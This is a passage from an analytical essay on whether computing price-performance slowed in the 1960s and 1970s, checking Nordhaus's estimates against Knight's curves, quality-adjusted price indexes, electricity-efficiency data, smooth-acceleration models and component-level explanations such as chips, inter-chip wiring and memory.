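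Nordhaus tested whether his chain of measures had drifted over the long run. The economist Ray Fair timed the Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, those times made the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion on the chained index. The two figures are very close for such a large range, but the test compares only the two ends of the chain. An error that entered in the 1960s and disappeared in 1981 would not show up in this test, but it would still distort the figures for the decades in between.

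Nordhaus also found that his measure kept pace with addition speed, but that comparison ends in 1978, just before the change of scale.

AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, a spreadsheet copy of the machine data from an earlier draft, notes that the figures appear to be orders of magnitude different from those in other sources. The group had not investigated why. If the gap is the same in every year, it doesn't affect growth rates, but the overrated machines do, because their error changes with the date.

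Modern benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. Nordhaus compared two tests of office software on the same 30 personal computers, sold between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar grew 27 percent a year on one and 46 percent on the other. He asked the publishers why but got no explanation. With so few machines over eleven months, the gap could be chance, but a chain of tests by the magazine *PC World* also gave slower growth than his own measure from 1992 to 2002, at 68 percent a year compared with 86 percent. So part of the fast pace of the 1990s depends on the choice of benchmark, although even 68 percent a year is more than twice the rate of the slow decades.

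### What it cost to run a small machine

For small machines such as the PDP-8, the estimated running cost can outweigh the price of the computer. The list gives the cost per unit with and without running costs, so the hourly running cost follows from the difference. Three recalculated cases, in 1996 dollars, show how it affects the trend:

| Machine | Purchase cost per hour of use | Running cost per hour | Cost per unit, purchase only | Cost per unit, with running costs |
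|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-1 (1960) | $50 | $12 | 20.1 cents | 24.8 cents |
| Data General Nova (1969) | $2.75 | $29 | 0.65 cents | 7.5 cents |
| IBM PC (1981) | $0.56 | $0.15 | 0.08 cents | 0.10 cents |

The Nova, a minicomputer that sold for $7,600, cost about one-eighteenth as much as the PDP-1 in real terms. It was also somewhat more powerful, so its purchase cost per unit of computation was about 31 times lower. But its estimated running cost was more than twice as high and made up about nine-tenths of its total cost. Progress from the PDP-1 to the Nova was therefore only 14 percent a year by total cost, compared with 46 percent by purchase cost alone.

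From the Nova to the IBM PC, the order is reversed, with total cost improving by 43 percent a year and purchase cost alone by 19 percent. The difference comes from running costs, which fell from $29 an hour to 15 cents, presumably because Nordhaus counted staff for the Nova but little more than electricity for the PC.

With running costs included, these machines improved slowly in the 1960s and quickly in the 1970s, and leaving those costs out reverses the pattern. Over the whole 21 years, both methods give an improvement of 30 percent a year. Running costs were a modest part of the total for both the PDP-1 and the IBM PC, so the choice mainly affects the figure for the machine between them.

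Which method is better depends on how people used the machine. If a company paid an operator to sit beside its Nova, the wage was part of the cost of computing, and switching to a self-service microcomputer saved that money. If a scientist ran the Nova alone, as many users later ran their PCs, the comparison counts a person's time in 1969 but not in 1981. Much of the measured gain in the 1970s would then come from leaving out that time.

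The staffing figures are weak evidence either way. According to the notes to the March 2002 list, the share of staff time charged to a machine varies from 1 to 100 percent, and the staffing estimate for LEO II, a British business computer, rests on "almost no evidence, and should not be used". Similar machines are also treated inconsistently. Recalculating from the list gives hourly running costs of $46 for the VAX 11/780 and $45 for the VAX 11/785, but only 16 cents for the VAX 11/750 of 1983, a smaller model that sold for $85,000. That is about the same as the list implies for an Apple II.

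Running costs have a much smaller effect across the whole list than in the three-machine example. Without them, growth between decade averages is 53 percent from the 1950s to the 1960s, 30 percent from the 1960s to the 1970s and 43 percent from the 1970s to the 1980s. With them, the figures are 51, 26 and 47 percent. Leaving them out makes the dip slightly shallower but does not move it. Running costs exceed purchase costs for 11 of the 29 machines from the 1970s but only 4 of the 20 from the 1960s, because the later group has more minicomputers. They make little difference for the large mainframes.

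Running costs therefore cannot have created the slowdown in the full sample. But they can easily change which decade looks slow in a comparison of a few hand-picked machines, as in Nordhaus's tables of representative computers. Comparisons between a minicomputer and a microcomputer should give figures both with and without running costs.

### Inflation in the 1970s

Nordhaus corrected his main series for inflation, so rising prices did not produce the slowdown in it. They can exaggerate one in figures that other people leave in current prices. The July 2001 draft's rates, converted to growth in computing per dollar, show the effect in each decade:

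| Decade | Inflation-adjusted | Current prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 53% | 51% |
| 1960s | 21% | 19% |
| 1970s | 37% | 26% |
| 1980s | 88% | 80% |
| 1990s | 83% | 79% |

The 1970s look almost as slow as the 1960s in current prices, but like the start of a recovery after adjustment. Adjustment changes the 1970s by 11 points and the 1960s by only about 2, so it affects when the slowdown appears to end as well as how severe it looks.

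Inflation-adjusted prices are the right ones for questions about technical progress. When wages and materials rise by 8 percent a year, a computer maker has to become about 8 percent more efficient each year just to hold its price steady, and current prices don't show that improvement. Inflation-adjusted prices are therefore the right ones for judging whether engineers slowed down in the 1970s, and for projecting the trend into a period with different inflation.

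Current prices are useful for a narrower question, such as how much computing a department could buy if its budget stayed at $100,000 a year throughout the decade. They are also the right basis for checking an old forecast stated in dollars of the day. But comparing a current-price figure for the 1970s with an inflation-adjusted one for the 1980s would exaggerate the speed-up.

A third measure compares the cost of computing with wages, which suits a company deciding whether to replace clerks with a machine. The slowdown looks much the same by this measure. In the medians that Nordhaus published in 2007, the amount of computing that an hour's wages could buy grew by 56 percent a year from the 1950s to the 1960s, 38 percent from the 1960s to the 1970s, and 33 percent from the 1970s to the 1980s. Measured in real prices, the growth rates were 53, 36 and 33 percent.

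## Do other records of computer prices show the same slow decades?

Several people measured the price of computing over the same years, some decades before Nordhaus. Their records cover different machines and use different measures of performance. The records also share data, so two may agree only because they contain the same machines. On the whole, they are better evidence for slow improvement in the 1970s than in the 1960s, and the earliest suggests that improvement in the 1960s was fast.

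### Knight's curves for the 1950s and 1960s

Kenneth Knight collected his data just as the supposed slowdown was starting. His *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966) gives two numbers for each of 225 machines: how many operations it did per second, and how many seconds of use a dollar of rent bought. Knight scored scientific and commercial work separately. He had no way to measure how much memory helped, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other specialists and built their opinions into his formula.

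In any one year, the more powerful machines gave fewer seconds per dollar, so the machines of that year scatter around a sloping line. Knight fitted such a line for each year, or for a group of years where he had few machines, and measured progress by how far the line moved. For scientific work he got:

ln(seconds per dollar) = 8.97 − 0.519 × ln(operations per second) − shift

The shift is 2.50 for machines of 1950 to 1952 and zero for those of 1962. The growth rate it implies depends on whether the customer holds the machine's power or the rent fixed. At fixed power, a dollar bought e^2.50, or about 12, times as many seconds in 1962 as around 1951, a gain of about 25 percent a year. At fixed rent, dividing 2.50 by 0.519 gives 4.82, and e^4.82 is about 123, so the same rent hired a machine 123 times as powerful, a gain of 55 percent a year.

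The answers differ because more expensive computers delivered more power per dollar. In Knight's data, a computer that rented for twice as much had about four times the power. The industry called this pattern Grosch's law, after Herb Grosch, who proposed it in the late 1940s.

In his summary, Knight reported that computing power at equal cost grew 81 percent a year for scientific work and 87 percent for commercial work between 1950 and 1962, but his equations don't support averages that high. Growth of 81 percent a year for eleven years would multiply power almost 700-fold, whereas the fitted line moved by a factor of 123. The table recalculates growth from the equations, taking 1951 as the date of the earliest group. The last row comes from Knight's sequel, *Evolving Computer Performance 1963-1967* (1968), which fitted 111 machines introduced between 1962 and 1966.

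| Years | Scientific, equal cost | Commercial, equal cost | Scientific, equal power | Commercial, equal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1959 | 41% | 43% | 20% | 18% |
| 1959–1962 | 99% | 86% | 43% | 33% |
| 1962–1966 | 115% | 161% | 28% | 47% |

In every column, progress was faster after 1959 than in the 1950s. Knight compared his new equal-cost rates with the old rates of 81 and 87 percent and concluded that progress had "possibly slightly accelerated". But his earlier equations imply old rates of only 54 or 55 percent, which makes the acceleration large. Rents are in current dollars, but inflation makes little difference because general prices rose only 1 or 2 percent a year in this period.

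This is hard to reconcile with the March 2002 draft, in which growth fell from 59 percent a year in the 1950s to 30 percent in the 1960s. It conflicts less with Nordhaus's 2007 article, in which growth from 1955 to 1965 was 53 percent a year, only slightly slower than in the previous ten years.

Knight's evidence has weak points. It ends in 1966, so it can't show whether progress slowed in the last years of the decade. In his first study he dropped machines that fell well short of their year's line and then refitted the line, but in his second he kept every machine, so the two sets of lines are not strictly comparable. The Shape of Code refitted the data and found steadier but slower progress in the earlier years. At equal power, seconds per dollar rose 15 percent a year from 1953 to 1961 for both kinds of work. From 1963 to 1967 the yearly change varied widely.

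The scores themselves look reasonable. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) compares four ways of estimating performance, including Knight's, each applied to more than 100 systems. When two methods' scores for the same systems are plotted against each other on logarithmic scales, they fall along a straight line. That makes very large errors unlikely, but the methods can still give different growth rates. If the line has a slope of 0.8, growth of 50 percent a year by one method is 38 percent by the other.

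Nordhaus's drafts show a slow 1960s even though he reused Knight's scores. One likely reason is machine size, which Knight's trend lines allow for. By Knight's scientific scores, a dollar of rent bought about 58 million operations on the large CDC 6600 in 1964 and about 0.4 million on the small PDP-8 in 1965. (Nordhaus's March 2002 draft has a much smaller gap, about threefold on purchase cost and 17-fold with running costs.) A trend line through all machines shows slower progress when more small machines join the list, even if every class of machine keeps improving.

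The same effect could matter more in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1980, the price of the typical machine in the March 2002 draft fell 19-fold. Under Grosch's law, operations per dollar rise in proportion to a machine's price, so the move to smaller machines alone would have hidden a 19-fold gain in operations per dollar, or 34 percent a year. The law can't have held for the whole decade, because by 1981 a unit of computation cost less on an IBM PC than on a VAX. But if it faded gradually, some of the slump reflects which machines were on sale.

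### Records that share McCallum's and Moravec's data

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom measured price trends for their *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008), a study of what it would take to simulate a human brain on a computer. According to AI Impacts, they used John McCallum's table of processor speeds and prices. MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per inflation-adjusted dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or 51 percent a year. For floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part), a tenfold gain took 7.7 years, or 35 percent a year.

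They found that growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then picked up, most recently to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years, or 93 percent a year. AI Impacts calls this close to Nordhaus's result. But this slowdown comes about ten years later than the 1960s and 1970s, and it fits the 2007 article better, where the slowest stretch is 1975 to 1985.

The slowdown Sandberg and Bostrom found is the most useful outside support for a slow 1970s. Nordhaus also used McCallum's table, but the March 2002 list uses it only from 1981, and the scores for the overrated machines of the 1970s came from elsewhere. Sandberg and Bostrom took all their figures from McCallum, so those scores can't have caused the slowdown they found. Its size is less clear, because the account by AI Impacts gives no rate for the slow years.

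Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published a longer record in 2006, and Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended its figures for MIPS per dollar to 2014. AI Impacts calculated that the extended series rose by 14.2 powers of ten in 74 years, or 56 percent a year, and by about 77 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Koh and Magee drew most of their computing data from Moravec, as Nordhaus did for his first draft. They also assumed a constant growth rate and fitted one straight line to the logarithms, so their result can't show whether any decade was slow.

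### Quality-adjusted price indexes

Economists measured computer prices separately, using different data and holding different things constant. Gregory Chow began this work in 1967 by regressing the rents of computers from the mid-1950s to 1965 on their multiplication time, memory size and access time (how quickly the machine reaches its memory). According to Nordhaus, early studies of this kind found that prices fell by 15 to 30 percent a year. If those are simple percentage declines, the computing that a dollar bought grew by 18 to 43 percent a year.

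Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, built the longest of these indexes, which covers 1951 to 1984, in *Computer Processors and Peripherals* (1990). Up to 1979 he used Montgomery Phister's compilation of roughly 100 mainframe models, and after that he used listings from the trade magazine *Computerworld*. He regressed price on memory and memory speed, tested whether the values of these features stayed stable between periods, and weighted mainframes and minicomputers by their share of sales. He included only newly introduced models and dropped those priced at about double what their features predicted, or more.

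Gordon's index, set at 100 in 1984, stands at 133,666 for 1951 and 33,293 for 1954. He gives the annual change to 1984 as −21.8 percent from 1951 and −19.4 percent from 1954. These are logarithmic rates, since ln(1,336.66) ÷ 33 is 0.218, and they correspond to growth in computing per dollar of 24 and 21 percent a year. An earlier version, Gordon's *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (1987), gives −19.8 percent for 1951 to 1984. That is a plain annual decline, so it can't be compared directly with −21.8. The 1987 index fell slightly further, about 1,480-fold compared with 1,340-fold.

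The index is unreliable for its first three years. It falls by a factor of four between 1951 and 1954, which is equivalent to 59 percent annual growth in computing per dollar, but the only observation for 1951 is the UNIVAC I. The average from 1954 is more reliable. Consumer prices rose almost fourfold between 1954 and 1984, so growth of 21 percent a year in current prices is about 27 percent after inflation. Nordhaus's 2007 regression gives 41 percent a year for the same thirty years.

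A thirty-year average can hide a slump, and here too there is little evidence for the middle of the period. For 1972 to 1979, Ellen Dulberger's data set of IBM and compatible mainframes has 19 new models, and Phister's has 41. Gordon and the March 2002 draft both use Phister's data, which the draft took from his data books for its commercial scores in the 1970s. The two records differ mainly in method.

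Official statistics don't show how fast computer prices fell in the earlier decades, because the quality-adjusted computer index that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) added to the US national accounts in 1985 goes back only to 1969. Gordon points out that in 1990 the accounts still assumed that computer prices had not changed at all before 1969. They therefore recorded no gain to buyers from the move from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits in the 1960s.

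A rough comparison using the BEA index, starting in 1969, shows about the same growth before and after 1990. Nordhaus lists the index's real rate of decline as 18.7 percent a year for 1969 to 2004 and 17.8 percent for 1990 to 2004, which together imply about 19.3 percent for 1969 to 1990. These declines correspond to growth of somewhere between 20 and 24 percent a year in both periods. By contrast, Nordhaus's own measure grew about 47 percent a year from 1969 to 1990 and 78 percent a year from 1990 to 2002.

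So the official index shows no speed-up around 1990 and no sign that the preceding twenty years were slow. But the comparison is coarse, because the average for 1969 to 1990 combines the 1970s, when Nordhaus finds slow growth, with the late 1980s, when he finds very fast growth.

### Why these indexes fall more slowly

The gap is too wide to come from differences in the machines alone. The table shows five of the indexes that Nordhaus set beside his own estimates:

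| Index | Years | Real price decline as listed |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| BEA, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, workstations and personal computers | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37.2% |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% |
| Nordhaus, computing power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
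| Nordhaus, computing power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

Nordhaus's own rates are logarithmic, equal to growth of 66 and 78 percent a year, but the other rates may not all be. His text gives the BEA decline for 1969 to 2004 as 23 percent a year and calls it logarithmic, while his table gives 18.7 percent. The two figures agree exactly if 18.7 percent is a plain decline and 23 percent is the matching growth rate. Either way, the quality-adjusted figures are well below his.

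Nordhaus attributes the gap to the two differences described earlier: the indexes put prices on a computer's features instead of its speed, and modern computers come with extras that get cheaper more slowly than computation. In his example the extras account for only about three percentage points a year, so the first difference would have to explain most of the gap. Paul Chwelos's study fits that explanation poorly, because it includes performance among the features that computer users said they valued, and its decline of 37 percent is still far smaller than Nordhaus's.

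The larger cause before 1980 seems to be how an index values extra performance. Jack Triplett, an economist who reviewed these methods, works through an invented case in *Performance Measures for Computers*. A UNIVAC of 1953 costs $400,000, and a "new computer" of 1955 costs $600,000 and has 1.5 times the performance, so cost per unit of performance has not changed. But if buyers pay only 0.7 percent more for each 1 percent of extra performance, the new machine is worth 1.35 UNIVACs and costs 1.5 times as much, so the index rises 11 percent. If the new machine instead has 1.8 times the performance, cost per unit of performance falls 17 percent, but the index falls only 4 percent.

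A quality-adjusted index compares a machine's price with what a machine of the same capability would have cost a year earlier. When big machines give more power per dollar, part of the gain from buying a bigger one is an economy of scale, which the index leaves out. Knight's equal-power rates also leave out this gain, while his equal-cost rates include it. His equal-power rates for the 1950s, about 20 percent a year, are close to Gordon's average of 21 percent.

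Gordon supplies a direct comparison with IBM's own machines. The IBM 650 of 1954 scores 119 on Knight's commercial index and the IBM 4331 of 1979 scores 564,000, at less than half the price in current dollars. He puts the change in performance per dollar at 36.9 percent a year, which again is a logarithmic rate and means growth of about 45 percent. His quality-adjusted index, covering much the same years, grew at less than half that pace. (He warns that Knight's weights for memory and speed date from the early 1960s and may have been obsolete by 1979.)

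The choice of machines adds to the gap. The BEA index that Gordon examined covered mainframes but not minicomputers or microcomputers, so it left out the savings of anyone who bought a cheaper kind of machine. Mainframes fell from 97 percent of US spending on computers in 1969 to 46 percent in 1984. The index also included peripherals such as tape drives and printers, whose prices fell more slowly than those of processors.

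Including old models can also make a price index fall more slowly. Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches distinguish an index meant to deflate spending from one meant to track the best price for performance on the market. The two would move together only if the prices of old machines dropped at once whenever a better one appeared. Gordon found that this usually didn't happen in the computer market, so older models stayed on sale at prices that were high for their performance. He therefore kept only new models.

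### Electricity used per computation

Electricity use offers a check that doesn't depend on prices. In *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation Over Time* (2009), Jonathan Koomey and colleagues divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used. They used only measured power figures.

From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years (56 percent growth a year). In the vacuum-tube years, 1946 to 1958, they doubled every 1.35 years (67 percent a year). Koomey and colleagues found still faster gains during the change from tubes to transistors, and slower gains when makers built computers from separate transistors. For personal computers, they doubled every 1.49 years (59 percent a year) from 1981 to 2009.

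They give no rate for the slow years, but subtraction gives a rough one. The whole period contains about 40 doublings, with 9 in the tube years and 19 in the personal-computer years. That leaves about 12 for 1958 to 1981, or 45 percent a year. Logic built from separate transistors needed about a tenth of the power of tubes. If that one-time gain came with the changeover around 1960, growth over the next twenty years would be closer to 37 percent a year. These figures are only a guide, because separately fitted trends don't have to add up to the overall trend.

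The results from Koomey and colleagues support a slump in the middle decades, but their speed figures rely on Nordhaus's scores. Any errors in those scores for machines of the 1960s and 1970s therefore carry over. Power measurements are also scarce for those years. Between army surveys that end in 1964 and studies of personal computers, the only main source Koomey and colleagues name is a 1978 paper on one supercomputer, the Cray-1.

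### Smooth acceleration as an alternative

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who compiled much of the early data, interpret the history differently. Both describe doubling times that shorten steadily through the century, and Kurzweil has the growth rate increasing exponentially. On this view, the 1960s and 1970s were an ordinary early stage of a continuous acceleration, and there is nothing special to explain about the 1980s.

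Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the idea on Koh and Magee's data. They had six series on storage, data transmission and calculation, including MIPS per dollar, and kept only the record-setters, the devices better than everything before them. Their curve for performance *y* in year *t* is:

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

When λ is zero, this becomes exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Otherwise the doubling time is ln 2 × [1 + λ(α + βt)] ÷ β, which changes linearly with *t*. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when performance would be infinite. Nagy and colleagues found that λ was negative in all six series and rejected constant exponential growth in each.

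They also tried Kurzweil's curve and an exponential with one break, whose date they estimated from the data. They compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The exponential with one break scored better than the smooth curve in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's curve scored worse than the smooth curve in four. The differences were too small for them to say which model was best.

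None of these curves can reproduce growth that is fast, then slow, then fast again. The smooth ones only speed up, and a line with one break has only two rates. The series for calculation also start long before electronic computers, so the jump in the 1940s dominates the fit, and a curve can follow that jump but fit the middle of the century poorly.

A curve whose logarithmic growth rate rises by a constant amount each year fits Nordhaus's postwar figures badly. The best such curve for performance per dollar at each break year from 1945 to 2005, as the 2007 regression gives it, speeds up from about 35 percent a year in 1945 to about 80 percent in 2005. In 1985 it puts performance per dollar about eight times higher than the regression does, a gap equal to ten years of growth at 24 percent instead of 53. The best curve for the March 2002 estimates hardly accelerates over the whole period and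 misses by less, about fivefold in 1980. Single machines often differ from the trend by a factor of three or more, but the regression line averages over many machines, so a fivefold or eightfold gap is hard to attribute to chance.

The postwar figures therefore fit a slump followed by a sharp recovery better than they fit smooth acceleration. Nagy and colleagues raise a fair objection, quoting the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that anyone who picks the segments can make them support any story. Nordhaus did choose his break years by the calendar. The bend in 1985 is so strong that it would probably still appear with different break years, but the weaker one at the start of the slump might not.

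### Which records show which slow decade

The table includes Nordhaus's 2007 estimates for comparison.

| Record | Years | Data in common with Nordhaus | Slow 1960s? | Slow 1970s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2007 | to 2006 | – | Slightly | Yes, until 1985 |
| Knight, 1966 and 1968 | 1944–1966 | Speed scores, which Nordhaus reused | No, at least up to 1966 | Record ends too early |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | to the 2000s | McCallum's table, for later machines | None reported | Yes, and the 1980s |
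| Koh and Magee; Muehlhauser and Rieber | to 2014 | Moravec's list | Single trend only | Single trend only |
| Gordon, quality-adjusted | 1951–1984 | Phister's data, in part | Long average can't tell | Long average can't tell |
| BEA, quality-adjusted | from 1969 | None apparent | Record starts too late | No sign in the 1969–1990 average |
| Koomey and colleagues, electricity | 1946–2009 | Speed scores | Probably | Possibly, on few measurements |
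| Nagy and colleagues, smooth curve | to the 2000s | Moravec's list, through Koh and Magee | Curve can't show one | Curve can't show one |

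## Can changes in electronic components explain the pattern?

The simplest explanation for uneven growth is that computers improve as fast as the parts inside them. When engineers invent a better switch or memory, makers redesign their machines around it and performance per dollar jumps. Once every maker has changed over, growth slows until the next invention. On this view, vacuum tubes produced the fast growth of the 1940s, transistors that of the 1950s and microprocessors that of the 1980s, and growth was slow in the period between transistors and microprocessors.

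The component explanation does not fit the middle decades well. Computing improved slowly then, even though makers were putting integrated circuits into computers and these were improving faster than any earlier component.

The effect of better electronic components on computing per dollar depends on whether they become cheaper or faster. If a machine costs $100,000, including $25,000 of electronics, and the same electronics become ten times cheaper, the machine costs $77,500 and a dollar buys 29 percent more computing. If the electronics instead become ten times faster at the old price, and the rest of the machine keeps up, a dollar buys ten times as much. The gain is larger because faster electronics spread the cost of the whole machine, including the cabinet and assembly, over more work, while cheaper electronics reduce only their own part of the cost.

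### Relays, tubes and transistors

Tubes brought speed, because they had no moving parts. The March 2002 list by Nordhaus includes three machines from the years of the change:

| Machine | Year | Switches | Additions per second | Price in 1996 dollars | Cost per unit of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays | 3.3 | $1.56 million | $15,200 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | Tubes | 5,000 | $3.30 million | $65.30 |
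| EDSAC | 1949 | Tubes | 710 | $579,000 | $12.00 |

ENIAC cost about twice as much as the Mark I but added 1,500 times as fast, and its cost per unit of computation was about 1/230 as high. That drop, between machines two years apart, exceeds the roughly 170-fold gain that Nordhaus's fitted line gives for the entire 1940s. The further fall in the cost of computation from ENIAC to EDSAC had little to do with switches. EDSAC added more slowly than ENIAC, but it had 28 times the memory and a much lower price, though that price is doubtful.

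Other things besides the switches changed between 1944 and 1946, so relay machines built after ENIAC are a better test of how much the switches mattered. A unit of computation cost $19,100 on the Bell Labs Model V of 1947, $4,100 on the Harvard Mark II of 1948 and $714 on the German Zuse Z5 of 1952. On the tube machines of 1951 to 1953, it cost between about $10 and $153, with a median of about $25. Computation on the Z5 therefore cost roughly 28 times as much as on the median tube machine.

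The move from relays to tubes could produce such a leap only once. Progress then continued at a steadier pace. The cost of a unit of computing fell 21-fold from ENIAC to the IBM 704 of 1956, so performance per dollar grew 36 percent a year. Both machines used tubes, but the 704 had about 450 times ENIAC's memory, so a good deal of the progress of the early 1950s came from improvements in memory and organisation.

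The arrival of transistors in the second half of the 1950s brought no comparable burst of growth. In 1961, a unit of computing cost 39 cents on BRLESC, which Nordhaus classes as a tube machine. This was within the range for transistor machines of 1960 to 1962, from 12 cents on the Burroughs 5000 to 95 cents on the Zuse Z23, though Nordhaus warns that his labels after 1960 are approximate. Early transistors were not a thousand times faster than tubes. In his 2007 regression, growth was slightly slower from 1955 to 1965 than in the previous ten years.

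### Cheap chips in slow computers

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) why the cost per component would keep falling. A small circuit and a slightly larger one need much the same piece of silicon and the same package, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each. Beyond some point, more chips come out defective and the cost per component rises. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, which is equivalent to components per dollar growing 58 percent a year.

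The forecast held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year and that cost per function had fallen "several thousand-fold". If that means 3,000-fold over fifteen years, the number of functions a dollar could buy grew about 70 percent a year. Finer manufacturing was part of the reason. Moore noted that the lines on a chip narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which was enough by itself to fit 25 times as many components into the same area.

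Over roughly the same years, 1960 to 1975, performance per dollar for whole computers grew by 30 percent a year in Nordhaus's March 2002 estimates and 47 percent in his 2007 estimates. The later timing fits no better. In 1975 Moore cut his forecast for chip density to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page on Moore's law, so growth in density was expected to slow just before computing began to improve faster.

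Defenders of the component hypothesis have two replies. One is that chips were too small a part of a computer's cost to matter much. Moore wrote in 1965 that packaging cost so much more than the silicon that makers had no incentive to reduce defects. Dulberger (1993), an economist at IBM, gives later figures in *Sources of Price Decline in Computer Processors*, using the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

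| Year | Output of office and computing equipment | Electronic components bought | Share of output | Share including purchases within the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $8.5 billion | $0.8 billion | 9% | 23% |
| 1977 | $15.8 billion | $1.5 billion | 9% | 25% |
| 1985 | $58.3 billion | $6.4 billion | 11% | 28% |

The smaller share is too low because firms such as IBM made many of their own chips. The larger share includes parts other than chips, such as sub-assemblies that one computer maker buys from another. The true share for the 1970s may lie between the two, though neither includes chips that a factory made for its own use.

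Memory chips are the component with the best price records. After inflation, the amount of memory a dollar could buy rose about 70 percent a year from 1977 to 1982, a logarithmic rate of 0.53. Multiplying that rate by a cost share of 9 to 25 percent gives a rough contribution of 5 to 14 percent a year to the whole machine. Chips could therefore improve this fast while computing grew by 24 to 30 percent.

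This reply explains why computers improved more slowly than chips. It doesn't explain why computers improved more slowly in the 1970s than in the 1950s, unless electronics had earlier made up a larger share of their cost. We can't check this with Dulberger's figures for that share, which start in 1972. The reply also doesn't explain the speed-up, because the share had barely risen by 1985.

Semiconductors' share of a computer's value is also poorly known, even for later years. In the 1987 census of manufactures, many firms reported circuit boards under the wrong heading, and the Census Bureau withheld the figures. In a talk that the National Academies published in summary, the economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that semiconductors explain about half of a computer's improvement if they make up 15 to 20 percent of its value, and nearly all of it if they make up 40 percent. He measured improvement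 with quality-adjusted price indexes, which fall much more slowly than Nordhaus's costs.

The other reply is that computer makers took years to adopt new chips. According to Moore, most commercial computer companies in 1965 were still designing machines with integrated circuits or had just begun producing them, so the circuits can't have improved computing much before the late 1960s. This delay could explain slow progress in the early 1960s, but Knight's records show fast progress in those years.

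The argument fails for the 1970s. If computers always contained chips that were five years out of date, the chips inside them would still improve by 70 percent a year. Only a lengthening delay reduces the growth rate, and the delay was short by about 1980. Memory chips of 64 kilobits first appear in Dulberger's sales records in 1979 and in her sample of large computers in 1981. Chips of 256 kilobits first appear in 1983 and 1984, respectively.

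### The wires between the chips

The slowdown in the late 1960s and 1970s was in the growth of machine speed. Nordhaus's 2007 article gives the clock speed and memory of the median machine in each decade. The annual growth rates of both dip along with that of performance per dollar.

| Median machines compared | Clock speed | Memory | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | 24% | 29% | 48% |
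| 1950s to 1960s | 26% | 57% | 53% |
| 1960s to 1970s | 14% | 11% | 36% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 4% | −8% | 33% |
| 1980s to 1990s | 35% | 70% | 110% |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 32% | 52% | 83% |

Some of this dip comes from buyers moving to smaller machines, which had slower clocks and less memory. Large IBM computers help separate out this effect, because their size hardly changed. The IBM 704 of 1956, the 360/65 of 1965 and the 370/168-3 of 1975 all cost between $7 million and $10 million in 1996 dollars. Additions per second grew 37 percent a year between the 704 and the 360/65, and 24 percent a year between the 360/65 and the 370/168-3. That is a drop of about 0.10 in logarithmic terms, compared with 0.12 for growth in performance per dollar between the median machines, which fell from 53 to 36 percent a year. The slowdown in speed gains is therefore large enough to account for most of the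 early slowdown in performance per dollar, though three machines are weak evidence.

Dulberger's figures for IBM's large processors suggest why machines gained speed slowly while their chips improved so fast. Each cycle of a processor's clock has to be long enough for signals to pass through both the chips and the wiring and connectors between them.

| IBM processor | First shipped | Cycle (billionths of a second) | Time in chips | Time between chips |
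|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 1973 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 3033 | 1978 | 57 | 29 | 28 |
| 3083 | 1982 | 26 | 17 | 9 |

In 1973, signals in the 168 spent half of every cycle outside the chips, so chips twice as fast would have raised its clock rate by a third, and infinitely fast chips would only have doubled it. Clock rates rose just 7 percent a year from 1973 to 1978, then 22 percent a year from 1978 to 1982, mainly because engineers cut the time signals spent between chips by two-thirds. Looking only at the chip misses this, because the relevant component was the whole circuit, including boards and cables, which improved much more slowly than the silicon.

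### Memory

Main memory in the 1960s consisted mostly of magnetic cores, tiny rings threaded on wires, each storing one bit by the direction of its magnetism. Semiconductor chips replaced them during the 1970s. If new components simply caused bursts of improvement, computing should have improved faster around then, but the switch happened during the slow period.

Memory did get much cheaper. In Dulberger's records, a kilobit of memory cost $1.81 in 1975 and 5 cents in 1984, a fall of about 33 percent a year, so a dollar bought 49 percent more each year. The price of a megabyte installed in a large computer fell more slowly, by about 24 percent a year, because it also covered the modules, cards and boards that held the chips. At that rate, a dollar bought about 31 percent more each year. An 8-megabyte memory needed about 32,000 chips in 1975. By the later 1980s, a memory 64 times as large,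 half a gigabyte, needed about 4,000.

Nordhaus's figures would have understated a rapid increase in memory, because many of his scores for the 1970s come from the Moravec formula, which gives memory little weight. Customers whose problems had been too large for the old memory gained far more than the formula shows. Computing may therefore have improved more in the 1970s than his figures show.

### Transistors that got faster as they shrank

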